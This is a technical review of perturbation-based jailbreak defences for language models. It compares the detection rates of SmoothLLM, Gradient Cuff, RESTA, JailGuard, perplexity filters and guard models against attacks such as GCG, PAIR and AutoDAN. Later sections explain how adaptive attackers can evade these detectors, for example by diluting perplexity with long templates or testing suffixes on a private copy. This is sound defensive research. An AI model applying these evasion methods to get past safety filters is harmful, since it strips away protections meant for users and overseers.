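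SmoothLLM did not necessarily let three-quarters of the attacks through, because Ji and colleagues count only refusals as successes. A reply that the prompt makes no sense counts as a failure of the defence. Changing 30% of characters also damages far more words than masking 30% of words, since a five-letter word has only a 17% chance of escaping the character changes, while masking leaves 70% of words intact. Still, a detector that counts refusals works only if the altered request is clear enough for the model to refuse, and filling the gaps clearly helps with that.

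The method also has a certificate against replaced words. Ji and colleagues calculated it for classifying film reviews and news stories, but not for jailbreaks, where the attacker usually adds words.

### How sharply refusals change around a prompt

A defender can add noise as weak as they like to a prompt's embeddings, whereas an edit to the text must change at least one character, which may split a token or reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses such noise to measure how quickly the refusal rate changes when the embeddings change slightly. Hu, Chen and Ho got the idea from their plots of the refusal rate, which changed faster around malicious prompts than around ordinary questions.

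Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get an answer on one run and a refusal on the next. Let $f(x)$ be the share of $N$ sampled replies to prompt $x$ that aren't refusals. Gradient Cuff has two steps:

1. Sample $N$ replies to the original prompt and reject it if $f(x) < 0.5$.
2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient of $f$ and reject the prompt if the gradient's length exceeds a threshold.

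The defender can't calculate this gradient directly, because counting stock refusal phrases isn't a smooth operation. Hu and colleagues estimate it from $P$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_P$:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(e \oplus \mu u_i) - f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $e$ is the list of token embeddings, $\mu$ is a small step (0.02 in the paper's tests), and $\oplus$ means adding the same vector to every token. A true gradient estimate would divide the sum by $P$. Omitting this division only changes the scale, and the defender sets the threshold on the same scale.

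With $N = P = 10$, the method needs up to 110 replies. If the model never refuses any copy of a prompt about baking bread, every difference is zero and so is $g$. If one noisy copy of another prompt gets a single refusal in ten replies, the difference is 0.1, which becomes 5 after division by $\mu$. A random direction in Llama 2's 4,096-dimensional embedding space has a length of about 64, so $g$ has a length of about 320.

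Ten directions are far too few to find the steepest one among 4,096 dimensions. They are almost at right angles to one another, so the length of $g$ is roughly

$$\frac{64}{\mu}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(f(e \oplus \mu u_i) - f(e)\big)^2}$$

This length measures how much the refusal rate varies between the original and the noisy copies. Some of that variation comes from sampling only ten replies each time. A prompt with a 20% chance of refusal would typically give a length of about 1,800 even if the noise had no effect. The second step can therefore catch prompts that the model refuses only occasionally, as well as prompts whose refusal rate changes sharply when noise is added.

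To set the threshold, the defender runs the method on ordinary prompts and chooses a value that keeps false alarms below a target. With a target of 5%, Hu and colleagues measured these average detection rates for six kinds of attack:

| Model | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69.8% | 88.3% |
| Vicuna | 29.6% | 74.3% |

The first step rejects only prompts that the model already refuses more than half the time, so most of its detections are attacks that would probably have failed anyway. The second step is the real test of the perturbation, and it caught 61% of the attacks that got past the first step on Llama 2 and 63% on Vicuna.

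Some of the same researchers later proposed a method that uses exact gradients and needs less computation. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) calculates how likely the model is to reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" and how strongly each token's embedding affects that probability. It then multiplies the embeddings of the most influential quarter of the tokens by 0.3 on Vicuna or 0.5 on Llama 2, and the model answers the altered prompt.

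This method needs only one extra forward and backward pass through the model before the model answers. But it always selects a quarter of the tokens, even in a harmless prompt such as a bread recipe, so it can neutralise an attack but does not detect whether there is one. The selected tokens could help a person examine a suspicious prompt.

### Voting on the first words of the answer

RESTA, introduced in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), also adds noise to embeddings, but it takes the vote while the model is writing. The defender makes ten noisy copies of the user's text and leaves the developer's instructions unchanged. The model predicts the first token of the answer from each copy, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to every copy before the model predicts the next token. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes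 the answer from the original prompt.

Ending the vote after 20 tokens saves computation, and it works because the opening words largely determine the rest. If the model predicts "I" for six copies and "Sure" for four, all ten continue from "I", which makes a refusal more likely on those four. The suffix is still in the prompt when the vote ends, but by then the first 20 tokens have usually determined whether the model will refuse.

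Hase and colleagues compared four kinds of embedding noise. Isotropic noise pushes an embedding in any direction. Hard directional noise only makes it longer or shorter, in case its direction carries the meaning. Soft directional noise scales the random change in each coordinate by that coordinate's value, and orthogonal noise moves the embedding only at right angles to itself. As noise increased, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from close to 94% to zero, at standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04 for isotropic noise and 0.2 to 1.2 for hard directional noise.

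These ranges differ mostly because the standard deviation applies to each number in the embedding for isotropic noise, but to a single move for hard directional noise. Isotropic noise changes all 5,120 numbers in an embedding of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, so a standard deviation of 0.04 moves the embedding a distance of about 2.9. Hard directional noise moves the embedding randomly along a single line, so a standard deviation of 1.2 typically moves it about 1.2. Measured by distance, the two kinds need fairly similar amounts of noise.

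Hase and colleagues tested whether embedding noise was necessary by altering characters instead, while keeping the token vote. GCG then succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna. With embedding noise, it succeeded 9% of the time at a setting that also gave better answers to ordinary prompts. This comparison may make character changes look worse than they are, because the character version used an 8% patch, and patches were the weakest kind of change in Robey and colleagues' tests.

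RESTA outputs only an answer and doesn't flag adversarial prompts. The split of votes on the first few tokens might help detect them, but Hase and colleagues use the votes only to choose the next token.

### Searching for noise that brings back a refusal

Lin and colleagues' detector tries different embedding noise until the model refuses or the search budget runs out. It flags the prompt if the model refuses and otherwise lets it through. The detector searches because their brute-force scans showed that working jailbreaks and refusals alternate as the noise gets stronger, so no single strength is reliable.

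Adding noise to the last token of the prompt restored refusals more often than adding it to the words that looked most harmful, the words that set up a fictional scene, or random tokens. Noise in the model's later layers rarely worked, probably because fewer layers remained to amplify it. The final method adds noise to the embeddings of the last token and some random tokens.

To guide the search, Lin and colleagues collected about 1,000 cases in which noise had restored a refusal, and found the vocabulary token closest to each altered embedding. Sometimes this was still the original token. Otherwise it was usually one of a few others, which they call anchor tokens. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, three tokens ("oH", "wohl" and "irement") accounted for 90% of the cases in their table. On Qwen2.5, "aquarium" alone accounted for 59%.

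The search has two stages. The first moves a token's embedding $e$ towards an anchor embedding $a$ in four equal steps:

$$e_j = e + \frac{j}{4}(a - e), \qquad j = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

After each step, the detector runs the model and checks for a refusal. The fourth step reaches the anchor, so Qwen2.5 might process the prompt with "aquarium" as its last token. If four steps towards one anchor don't produce a refusal, the detector tries the next anchor.

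If no anchor works, the second stage adds noise of random strength, initially between −30 and +30, to a randomly chosen number in the embedding. The detector narrows this range whenever the model replies with gibberish. Detection rose steeply over the first 16 tries and reached about 90% within 50.

It isn't clear why the anchors work. Lin and colleagues give the anchors' distribution only for noise that restored a refusal. Unsuccessful noise of the same strength might end up near the same tokens, in which case the anchors would reflect the layout of the embedding space more than anything about refusals. They are still useful in practice, and the defender needs to find them only once per model. Finding them took brute-force searches on 30 prompts, at about one GPU-hour each. Anchors from Qwen2.5 also gave an 87% defence success rate on the newer Qwen3.

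Llama 2 and Vicuna probably share anchors mainly because Vicuna started from Llama's weights. Lin and colleagues attribute the shared anchors to the models' shared tokenizer, but a tokenizer determines which tokens exist and doesn't set their embeddings.

Allowing more tries per prompt catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. If each try had a 0.04% chance of making the model refuse a harmless prompt, 50 tries would flag 2% of harmless prompts and 300 would flag 11%.

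### Reaching a model through its interface

A company that rents a model through an interface can send it text but can't alter its embeddings. Lin and colleagues get around this with a surrogate, an open model that the defender runs separately. The defender searches for noise that makes the surrogate refuse, converts the altered embedding to the nearest token, and puts the corresponding word into the original prompt. If the rented model refuses this new prompt, the detector flags the original.

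With one substitution per prompt, this caught 33% of PAIR attacks on GPT-4.1 and 27% on Gemini 2.5. Lin and colleagues then collected several kinds of successful noise for each prompt and converted each to several nearby tokens. Trying all of these raised the rates to 71% and 83%. They don't give false-alarm rates for these two models, which is a serious omission because every extra substitution is another chance for a harmless prompt to be refused.

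By this point, the method is a word-substitution detector. The embeddings only help choose the words, so it would be useful to compare the method with one that makes the same number of random substitutions.

### What each signal can pick up

The methods need the following access:

| Method | What the defender reads | Access to the protected model | Extra model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Disagreement, or refusals in every answer | Text only | Word vectors |
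| Paraphrase | Nothing; answers the new prompt | Text only | Paraphraser |
| Retokenization | Nothing; answers the re-split prompt | Control of the tokenizer | None |
| Semantic smoothing | Majority of refusals | Text only | Judge and trained selector |
| Self-denoising | Most common outcome | Text only | None |
| Gradient Cuff | Refusal rate and its local slope | Embeddings | None |
| Token Highlighter | Nothing; answers the weakened prompt | Weights and gradients | None |
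| RESTA | Votes on the next token | Embeddings and token choice | None |
| Lin and colleagues' search | Any refusal | Embeddings, or text only with a surrogate | Surrogate for text-only access |

Erase-and-check needs no access to the protected model, because a separate filter judges harmfulness. It therefore also works when the protected model rarely refuses. On a model like Alpaca, the refusal count and the slope of the refusal rate both stay near zero even after the perturbation breaks the suffix. Disagreement may also be low, since the model gives a harmful answer to the plain request too.

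Detectors based on refusal, disagreement and slope also tend to make errors on the same harmless prompts. Suppose a novelist asks about poisons, and the model refuses one time in five however the defender alters the question. A detector that flags a prompt if the model refuses any of ten altered copies would flag this one 89% of the time. JailGuard's eight answers would include a refusal 83% of the time, and that refusal would probably differ enough from the other answers to count as disagreement. The refusal rate measured by Gradient Cuff would vary from sampling alone.

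All three signals also miss attacks that keep getting the same harmful answer however the defender changes the prompt. Combining the signals would therefore help less than their separate detection rates suggest. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, together they would miss 0.1%, but if they all missed the same attacks, the combination would still miss 10%. A harm filter that checks the prompt or the answers makes different mistakes, so it is a better choice for a second check than another way of counting refusals.

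## Which attacks are caught when the attacker does not know of the detector?

Against an attacker who doesn't know of the detector, the result depends heavily on the kind of attack. Lin and colleagues compared their noise search with four other defences against five attacks. GCG appends gibberish to the request, while PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo write fluent text. The random-search attack adds a suffix to a hand-written template, changing a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at a time. The few-shot attack puts example exchanges into the prompt. The table shows the attack success rates in percent:

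| Model | Defence | GCG | Random search | Few-shot | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 80 | 89 | 95 | 69 | 75 |
| | Perplexity filter | 3 | 88 | 92 | 69 | 75 |
| | Erase-and-check | 17 | 24 | 21 | 6 | 37 |
| | SmoothLLM | 4 | 68 | 55 | 55 | 52 |
| | RESTA | 2 | 44 | 35 | 30 | 44 |
| | Noise search | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 19 | 85 | 91 | 31 | 60 |
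| | Perplexity filter | 2 | 71 | 91 | 31 | 60 |
| | Erase-and-check | 10 | 29 | 24 | 6 | 34 |
| | SmoothLLM | 12 | 72 | 60 | 25 | 53 |
| | RESTA | 8 | 50 | 38 | 22 | 49 |
| | Noise search | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 29 |

On Vicuna, every defence stops most gibberish attacks. Even deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 10% in tests by Robey and colleagues, though PAIR's stayed at 82%. Fluent attacks are much harder to stop. SmoothLLM blocks only about a fifth of the PAIR prompts that work on Vicuna and about a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. The noise search does far better, though it is weakest against AutoDAN-Turbo.

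Gibberish suffixes are usually easy to stop, but less so on Qwen2.5. GCG succeeded 19% of the time without a defence and 12% with SmoothLLM, so most of the working attacks survived the typos. Qwen2.5 may have been close to answering these requests anyway, so that even a damaged suffix was enough. Or suffixes may affect Qwen2.5 more strongly, which would fit Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix made for one request works on others more often on Qwen2.5 than on Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. In either case, a detector's results against GCG on Vicuna don't reliably predict its results on other models.

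Erase-and-check lets through 17% of GCG attacks on Vicuna despite its certificate, which guarantees only that a short suffix can't hide a request that the filter recognises on its own. Chao and colleagues, who measured the same 17%, used Llama Guard as the filter and erased up to 20 tokens, the usual length of a GCG suffix. The attacks that got through must therefore be mostly requests that Llama Guard would have missed even without a suffix.

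Lin and colleagues' figures for Vicuna and Llama 2 aren't an independent check on Chao and colleagues' results, because Lin and colleagues almost certainly took them from JailbreakBench. The two papers give 24 comparable figures for GCG, PAIR and random search against the undefended models, the perplexity filter, erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, and 23 of them are identical. Lin and colleagues' Qwen2.5 figures are new.

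### Detection on commercial models

On the commercial models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, where Lin and colleagues had to substitute words instead of adding noise, they detected these shares of successful attacks with many substitutions per prompt:

| Model | PAIR | Few-shot | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 68% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 83% | 79% | 76% |

With only one substitution per prompt, detection of AutoDAN-Turbo fell to 18% on GPT-4.1 and 22% on Gemini 2.5. The paper gives no results for GCG or random search on either model, so the table doesn't show how well the method detects adversarial suffixes on these models.

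### Two results for random search

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the success of random-search attacks to near zero. Chao and colleagues found similarly low rates on GPT-3.5 (4%) and Llama 2 (0%), but 68% of attacks still succeeded on Vicuna and 56% on GPT-4. Robey is an author of both papers and later reprinted the 68% figure unchanged.

The two tests differed in almost every setting:

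| | Near-zero result | 68% result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
| Number of copies | 5 to 10, best setting reported | 10 |
| Characters altered | 2% to 20%, best setting reported | 10% |
| Judge for the vote | GPT-4 | Llama Guard |
| Judge for the outcome | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |

The requests probably don't explain the difference in success rates, because JailbreakBench's requests are harder for attackers and should have lowered the rate in Chao and colleagues' test. The judges used to score the attacks probably don't explain it either, since each agreed with human experts on about 90% of answers.

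The choice of judge for the vote matters more. In Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. If three of ten altered copies of a prompt draw a harmful answer, SmoothLLM usually returns one of the answers that Llama Guard passed. At those error rates, about 22% of the passed answers are harmful, whereas a perfect judge would pass only harmless ones.

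Even so, the judge's errors can't explain the whole gap. If Llama Guard's error rates were the same in this test, 68% of the final answers could be harmful only if at least two-thirds of the altered copies produced harmful answers. Even with a perfect judge, SmoothLLM would then have found a harmful majority for most prompts and returned harmful answers. For attack success to be near zero on the same model, the typos themselves must break the attack more often.

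The most likely cause is a higher rate of character changes. A five-letter word has a 59% chance of surviving intact when 10% of characters change, but only a 33% chance at 20%. Robey and colleagues tried both rates and reported whichever setting worked best, while Chao and colleagues used 10% throughout. Running both rates on the same prompts with the same judges would show whether this is the cause.

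The template probably explains why the attack survives light typos on Vicuna. Chao and colleagues also tested a popular hand-written role-play with no suffix, and SmoothLLM reduced its success on Vicuna only from 90% to 73%. Random search needed just two queries per request on Vicuna, on average, so its starting prompt was already close to working. (That count leaves out the work of preparing the template and the initial suffix.)

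But this explanation doesn't fit the GPT models. Random search needed three queries on GPT-3.5, where SmoothLLM cut its success rate from 93% to 4%. It needed about a thousand on GPT-4, where the rate fell only from 78% to 56%. The number of queries used to find an attack is therefore a poor predictor of whether typos will make it fail.

The 0% attack success rate on Llama 2 may partly reflect the model's tendency to refuse even harmless requests, and it doesn't show that SmoothLLM protects Llama 2 in general. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the few-shot attack succeeded on Llama 2 84% of the time with SmoothLLM and 98% without it.

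### What JailGuard's 86% measures

Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard, which looks for disagreement between the answers to altered copies of a prompt, classified 86.14% of text prompts correctly. Their text collection has 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompts with planted instructions and 6,000 harmless prompts, so a detector that called everything harmless would score 60%. Their other figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 14%. At that rate, an accuracy of 86.14% means that JailGuard caught about 86% of the attacks.

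The attacks all worked on GPT-3.5. For the jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts whose answers received the highest score for harmfulness, and two of the researchers then checked each prompt by hand. This makes the detection rate more meaningful than one that includes failed attacks, which the model would have refused anyway. The harmless prompts came from general collections of instructions, so they include few borderline questions, which are the most likely to draw a refusal.

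The collection covers seven kinds of jailbreak and five kinds of planted instruction. JailGuard was more than 70% accurate on ten of the twelve, so it was weak on at least two despite its 86.14% average. One of the jailbreaks adjusts the model's settings, which changing the prompt's wording can't undo. None of the jailbreaks is GCG, so the average is almost no evidence of how well JailGuard detects adversarial suffixes.

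SmoothLLM was the best of the rival text methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, about 12 percentage points behind JailGuard. It was at a disadvantage on half of the attacks, because a planted instruction often produces neither a refusal nor harmful content for SmoothLLM's vote to detect. The comparison supports the claim that JailGuard covers more kinds of attack, but doesn't show that measuring disagreement detects jailbreaks better than counting refusals does.

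### An independent test

All the figures so far for JailGuard and the noise search come from the people who designed those methods. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested SmoothLLM, Gradient Cuff and several other defences. Some of the team had worked on one of these, SelfDefend, but the team had designed none of the others. Their survey lists JailGuard, but they didn't test it. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

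Three of the nine attacks repeat their search with each defence in place. The following table gives success rates, in percent, on Vicuna for four attacks whose prompts stayed fixed. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks, the collected prompts are jailbreaks that people had shared, and DrAttack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | Collected prompts | DrAttack |
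|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 66 | 47 | 78 |
| Perplexity filter | 3 | 66 | 47 | 78 |
| SmoothLLM | 14 | 52 | 40 | 41 |
| Gradient Cuff | 9 | 31 | 19 | 66 |
| Llama Guard, reading the prompt | 37 | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| SelfDefend, judging intent | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

SmoothLLM does worse here than in its original paper. GCG still succeeded 14% of the time with 10% of the characters swapped, compared with less than 1% at the better settings in that paper. Part of the difference may come from the judges, but GCG's success rate against SmoothLLM on a model like Vicuna is probably closer to 14% than to zero.

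Gradient Cuff, which measures how the refusal rate changes under noise, cut the success rates of three of the four attacks by more than half but had little effect on DrAttack. SmoothLLM did better on DrAttack than on AutoDAN or the collected prompts, perhaps because the typos it adds make it hard for the model to reassemble the pieces of the split-up request. The two methods therefore miss somewhat different attacks, even though both depend on the model refusing.

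Attacks succeeded less often on Llama-3-8B, a newer model with stronger safety training, even without a defence. GCG succeeded 13% of the time without a defence, 8% with Gradient Cuff and 2% with SmoothLLM. AutoDAN succeeded only 2% of the time without a defence, so we can't learn much about any defence from its results on this model.

Wang and colleagues rank SmoothLLM last on Llama-3-8B, with an average attack success rate of 30.3% across all nine attacks, compared with 23.7% with no defence. This result is due to ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Its success rate rose from 22.7% with no defence to 89.3% with SmoothLLM. Across the other eight attacks, the average was 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no defence.

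A few typos are unlikely to make a model four times as compliant, and the same jump appears on Vicuna, so a problem with how the test ran or scored the conversations seems more likely. The fairer reading is that SmoothLLM stops most GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B and has roughly no effect, on average, on the other attacks.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter does better than SmoothLLM against GCG on Vicuna in both comparisons, and it needs only one pass of a language model over the prompt. If a prompt has tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, the prompt's perplexity is

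$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

GCG suffixes have high perplexity because they are full of unlikely tokens, while each word in ordinary text is fairly predictable. Chao and colleagues calculated perplexity with Llama 2. Robey and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among JailbreakBench's own prompts, so that no plainly worded request would trigger the filter.

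Fluent attacks such as PAIR pass a perplexity filter because their text is not improbable. Random-search prompts pass because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so a long, probable template can offset an improbable suffix. In a made-up example, a 16-token request with an average $-\ln p$ of 4 is followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The perplexity is about 880, compared with 55 for the request alone. Adding a 300-token template with an average of 2.5 in front lowers the perplexity to about 19, below that of the request alone, although the suffix is as improbable as before.

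Calculating perplexity over short stretches of the prompt would solve the dilution problem, but it wouldn't help against suffixes made of likely tokens, which some search methods are designed to produce. A threshold low enough to catch these suffixes would also flag code, unusual names and text in other languages.

The filter's success against GCG also depends on which model the attacker targeted. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 4% of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna got past it, but 62% of those made for Llama-3-8B did. This may be because Llama 3 has a much larger vocabulary than Llama 2. A suffix built from Llama 3's tokens contains more whole words, and when Llama 2 splits a long word into pieces, the later pieces are easy to predict.

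Perturbation seems to help here, as only 2% of the same Llama-3-8B prompts got past SmoothLLM. But 87% of these attacks had failed even without a defence, so the model would have refused many of the "caught" prompts anyway.

### Looking for the point where the suffix begins

Alshaalan and Rodrigues's change-point detector, from May 2026, looks for a sudden shift in the model's uncertainty within the prompt. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $p_t(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w$ at position $t$, the entropy there is

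$$H_t = -\sum_w p_t(w)\ln p_t(w)$$

Entropy measures how unsure the model is about the next token, while perplexity measures how surprising the actual tokens are. A suffix of fairly likely words can still leave the model unsure what comes next, so entropy may reveal suffixes that a perplexity filter misses.

A standard way to find a shift is to keep a running total of how far the entropy exceeds a normal level $b$, resetting it to zero whenever it would become negative:

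$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + H_t - b)$$

Suppose $b = 3$, ordinary text averages 2.5, and the suffix averages 4. The total stays near zero during the request, then grows by about 1 per token, reaching about 20 by the end of a 20-token suffix. A 300-token template in front makes no difference, because the total starts growing only when the suffix begins. Where the growth starts also suggests where the suffix is, which neither a refusal count nor an overall perplexity score can do.

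This approach suits suffix attacks, including fluent ones, because they join two pieces of text with different origins. A role-play written in one style throughout has no such join, so a detector would have to rely on some other sign, such as the prompt's effect on the model's answer.

### Reading the model's reaction in one pass

A detector can look for that effect without altering the prompt. In a single pass, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of its answer. When the prompt asks for a bread recipe, an answer that begins "I cannot" should be very unlikely. When a jailbreak barely works, an agreeable opening may be the most likely, with a refusal a close second. A classifier trained on the logits, from which these probabilities are computed, can learn to distinguish the two cases.

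This method uses some of the same information as SmoothLLM, since a few typos can make the model refuse a prompt it was already close to refusing. It takes much less compute than generating ten answers. However, it requires access to the output probabilities and example attacks to train on, and it would work poorly against an attack that makes refusal very unlikely.

GradSafe, another detector that leaves the prompt unaltered, shows that the performance of such methods can depend heavily on the protected model. It pairs the prompt with an agreeable reply and checks whether the resulting gradients resemble those of known unsafe prompts. Wang and colleagues found that it flagged 96% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3-8B and none on Vicuna. They attribute the drop to Vicuna's weaker safety training and give the same explanation for Gradient Cuff.

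### Guard models

A guard model is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts or answers, so it works equally well in front of a weakly trained model. Lin and colleagues compared their noise search with Llama Guard 3, from Meta, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it decides. These are the detection rates for successful attacks:

| Attack | Target | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner | Noise search |
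|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna | 74% | 99% | 100% |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5 | 61% | 97% | 87% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 49% | 76% | 65% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 2 | 32% | 68% | 68% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Qwen2.5 | 18% | 65% | 52% |

The noise search clearly beats Llama Guard 3, but GuardReasoner matches or beats the noise search in four of the five rows. Lin and colleagues still prefer their own method because they found that GuardReasoner flagged 38% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test collection.

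That figure is hard to reconcile with the independent test by Wang and colleagues, who also ran GuardReasoner on AlpacaEval. The highest false-alarm rate they found there for any defence was 8.3%, for Gradient Cuff. Lin and colleagues may have used a different version of GuardReasoner or different instructions. Until someone explains the gap, Lin and colleagues' case for preferring the noise search to GuardReasoner is weak.

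In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate of the nine attacks was lowest on both models when GuardReasoner read only the prompt, at 13.5% on Llama-3-8B and 15.6% on Vicuna. With Gradient Cuff, the better of the two perturbation methods, the attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B, the model with strong safety training, and 41.1% of the time on Vicuna.

Perturbation can also help a guard model catch more attacks. Llama Guard, reading the whole prompt once, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 89% to 37%. When Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard inside erase-and-check, the rate fell from 80% to 17%. The two tests used different suffixes and outcome judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the deletions roughly halved the share of working attacks that got through. Erase-and-check also cut the success rate of the hand-written role-play prompt on Vicuna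 from 90% to 1%, even though that prompt had no suffix to remove.

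## How well does detection hold against an attacker who knows of it?

Most tests so far reused prompts that had worked on an undefended model, so their detection rates are for prompts that nobody designed to evade a detector.

Suppose a search can find 100 working suffixes for a request, but only one still works after the detector changes the input. A tester who picks suffixes at random will find that the detector stops them 99% of the time. An attacker who knows of the detector can try all 100 on a private copy and use only the one that still works, so the detector won't stop the attack.

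### What a fair test requires

Defences against adversarial images have often failed against attackers who know how they work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, all supposed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. They broke six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more, although nearly all had been through adaptive tests by their designers. One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, detected adversarial images by adding random noise and measuring how the classifier's scores changed, an idea close to the one behind the prompt detectors.

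The designers' tests often failed because they reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' own, but Tramèr and colleagues had to fit each one to its target, and no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They chose the thirteen before attacking them, so they didn't pick only the ones they could beat.

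*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke all twelve published language-model defences tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. None of the twelve was a perturbation detector like those described here. The nearest was MELON, which looks for planted instructions by running an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced and checking whether the agent takes the same actions. The finding is a good reason to distrust designers' own tests, but it isn't direct evidence about SmoothLLM or erase-and-check.

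A fair test has to assume the attacker knows the method, as security researchers normally do, because anyone can read how these detectors work. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the search used no information about the defence and 95% when it did.

The attacker also needs a search suited to the detector and enough computing power to run it. Nasr and colleagues don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. Computing power matters especially for perturbation detectors, because a search that runs the whole detector at every step must process all the altered copies each time. A detector can therefore look strong just because the tester had too little computing power and stopped the search early.

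Automated search isn't enough on its own either. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in their red-teaming competition together succeeded every time. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, in case a search had exploited the judge's errors instead of getting past the defence.

### SmoothLLM and a differentiable stand-in

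GCG follows gradients, and SmoothLLM doesn't provide any, because changing random characters and counting votes aren't differentiable. Robey and colleagues therefore attacked a differentiable stand-in that applies the smoothing to tokens instead of text. They then tried the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM, using ten perturbed copies of each prompt, and found them no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes.

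This could mean that SmoothLLM is hard to beat, or that the stand-in behaves too differently from SmoothLLM for an attack on one to work on the other. The success rate on the stand-in would help distinguish these explanations. If the suffixes beat the stand-in and then failed on SmoothLLM, the stand-in was a poor copy. If they failed on both, either the search was weak or smoothing makes suffixes hard to find.

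Robey and colleagues don't treat the matter as closed. They end by calling for research into "robust attacks" that randomised defences can't cheaply stop.

### Three attempts on RA-LLM

RA-LLM deletes random tokens from the prompt and counts how often the model refuses the shortened versions. A longer adversarial string is less likely to be deleted completely, so Cao and colleagues tested an attack that repeats the string several times in the prompt. The attack's success rate against RA-LLM fell from 11% to between 3% and 6%.

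But repeating the string also made the attack much less effective on the undefended model, where success fell from 100% to between 31% and 46%. RA-LLM answers the original prompt when it lets one through, so an attack that gets past it should also work on the undefended model. Of the attacks that still worked on that model, between 10% and 18% got past RA-LLM, compared with 11% when the string wasn't repeated. So RA-LLM was no better at catching the repeated strings, and fewer attacks got past it because fewer worked in the first place.

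Cao and colleagues next ran two existing attacks directly against the defended model. These were AutoDAN and Tree of Attacks, which uses a second language model to refine the prompt. Neither produced a working jailbreak. Yet in the same paper, 12% of popular hand-written jailbreaks got past RA-LLM on Vicuna, and AutoDAN starts from a hand-written jailbreak. An attacker who knows of the defence can still use the hand-written prompts, so an adaptive attack that does worse than they do probably searched poorly.

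Cao and colleagues suspect the same. RA-LLM returns one fixed refusal for every prompt it rejects, so an attacker can't tell from the replies which failed attempts came close to succeeding. This is a real obstacle for an outsider who sees only the replies, but much less of one for an attacker who runs a private copy and can see how many of the thinned prompts the model refused.

In their last test, the researchers ran GCG on Vicuna while deleting random tokens during the search. The search made no progress, and its score stayed near the starting value. They had considered a version that accounted for RA-LLM's whole check, but chose the simpler one because they estimated that each step of the full version would take about 20 times as much computation. We can therefore conclude little from this result about an attacker with more computing power.

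One of their explanations does count in RA-LLM's favour. A successful attack has to work on the original prompt and also on most of the thinned copies. Fewer suffixes can do both than can do the first alone, so suffixes that beat RA-LLM should be harder to find even with a good search, though how much harder is unknown.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Seven of the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues examined relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. The network still had weak points, but the defence hid the gradient that would lead a search to them. This happens when a defence contains a step that has no gradient, or when its randomness gives the search a different gradient each time. Attackers overcame these problems by approximating the missing gradient or averaging over the randomness. SmoothLLM and RA-LLM have both features, so we would expect a gradient search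 to fail against them whether or not good attacks exist.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that hidden gradients are often the main source of robustness in defences that add random noise to a network.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that include an attacker with less information doing better than one with more, and an attacker gaining nothing from extra freedom. The RA-LLM tests show something similar to both. Old hand-written prompts did better than prompts from a search that targeted the defence, and longer adversarial strings did worse than short ones, although an attacker with room for a long string could always have used the short one. The comparison is loose, because the string tests used plain repetition and no new search.

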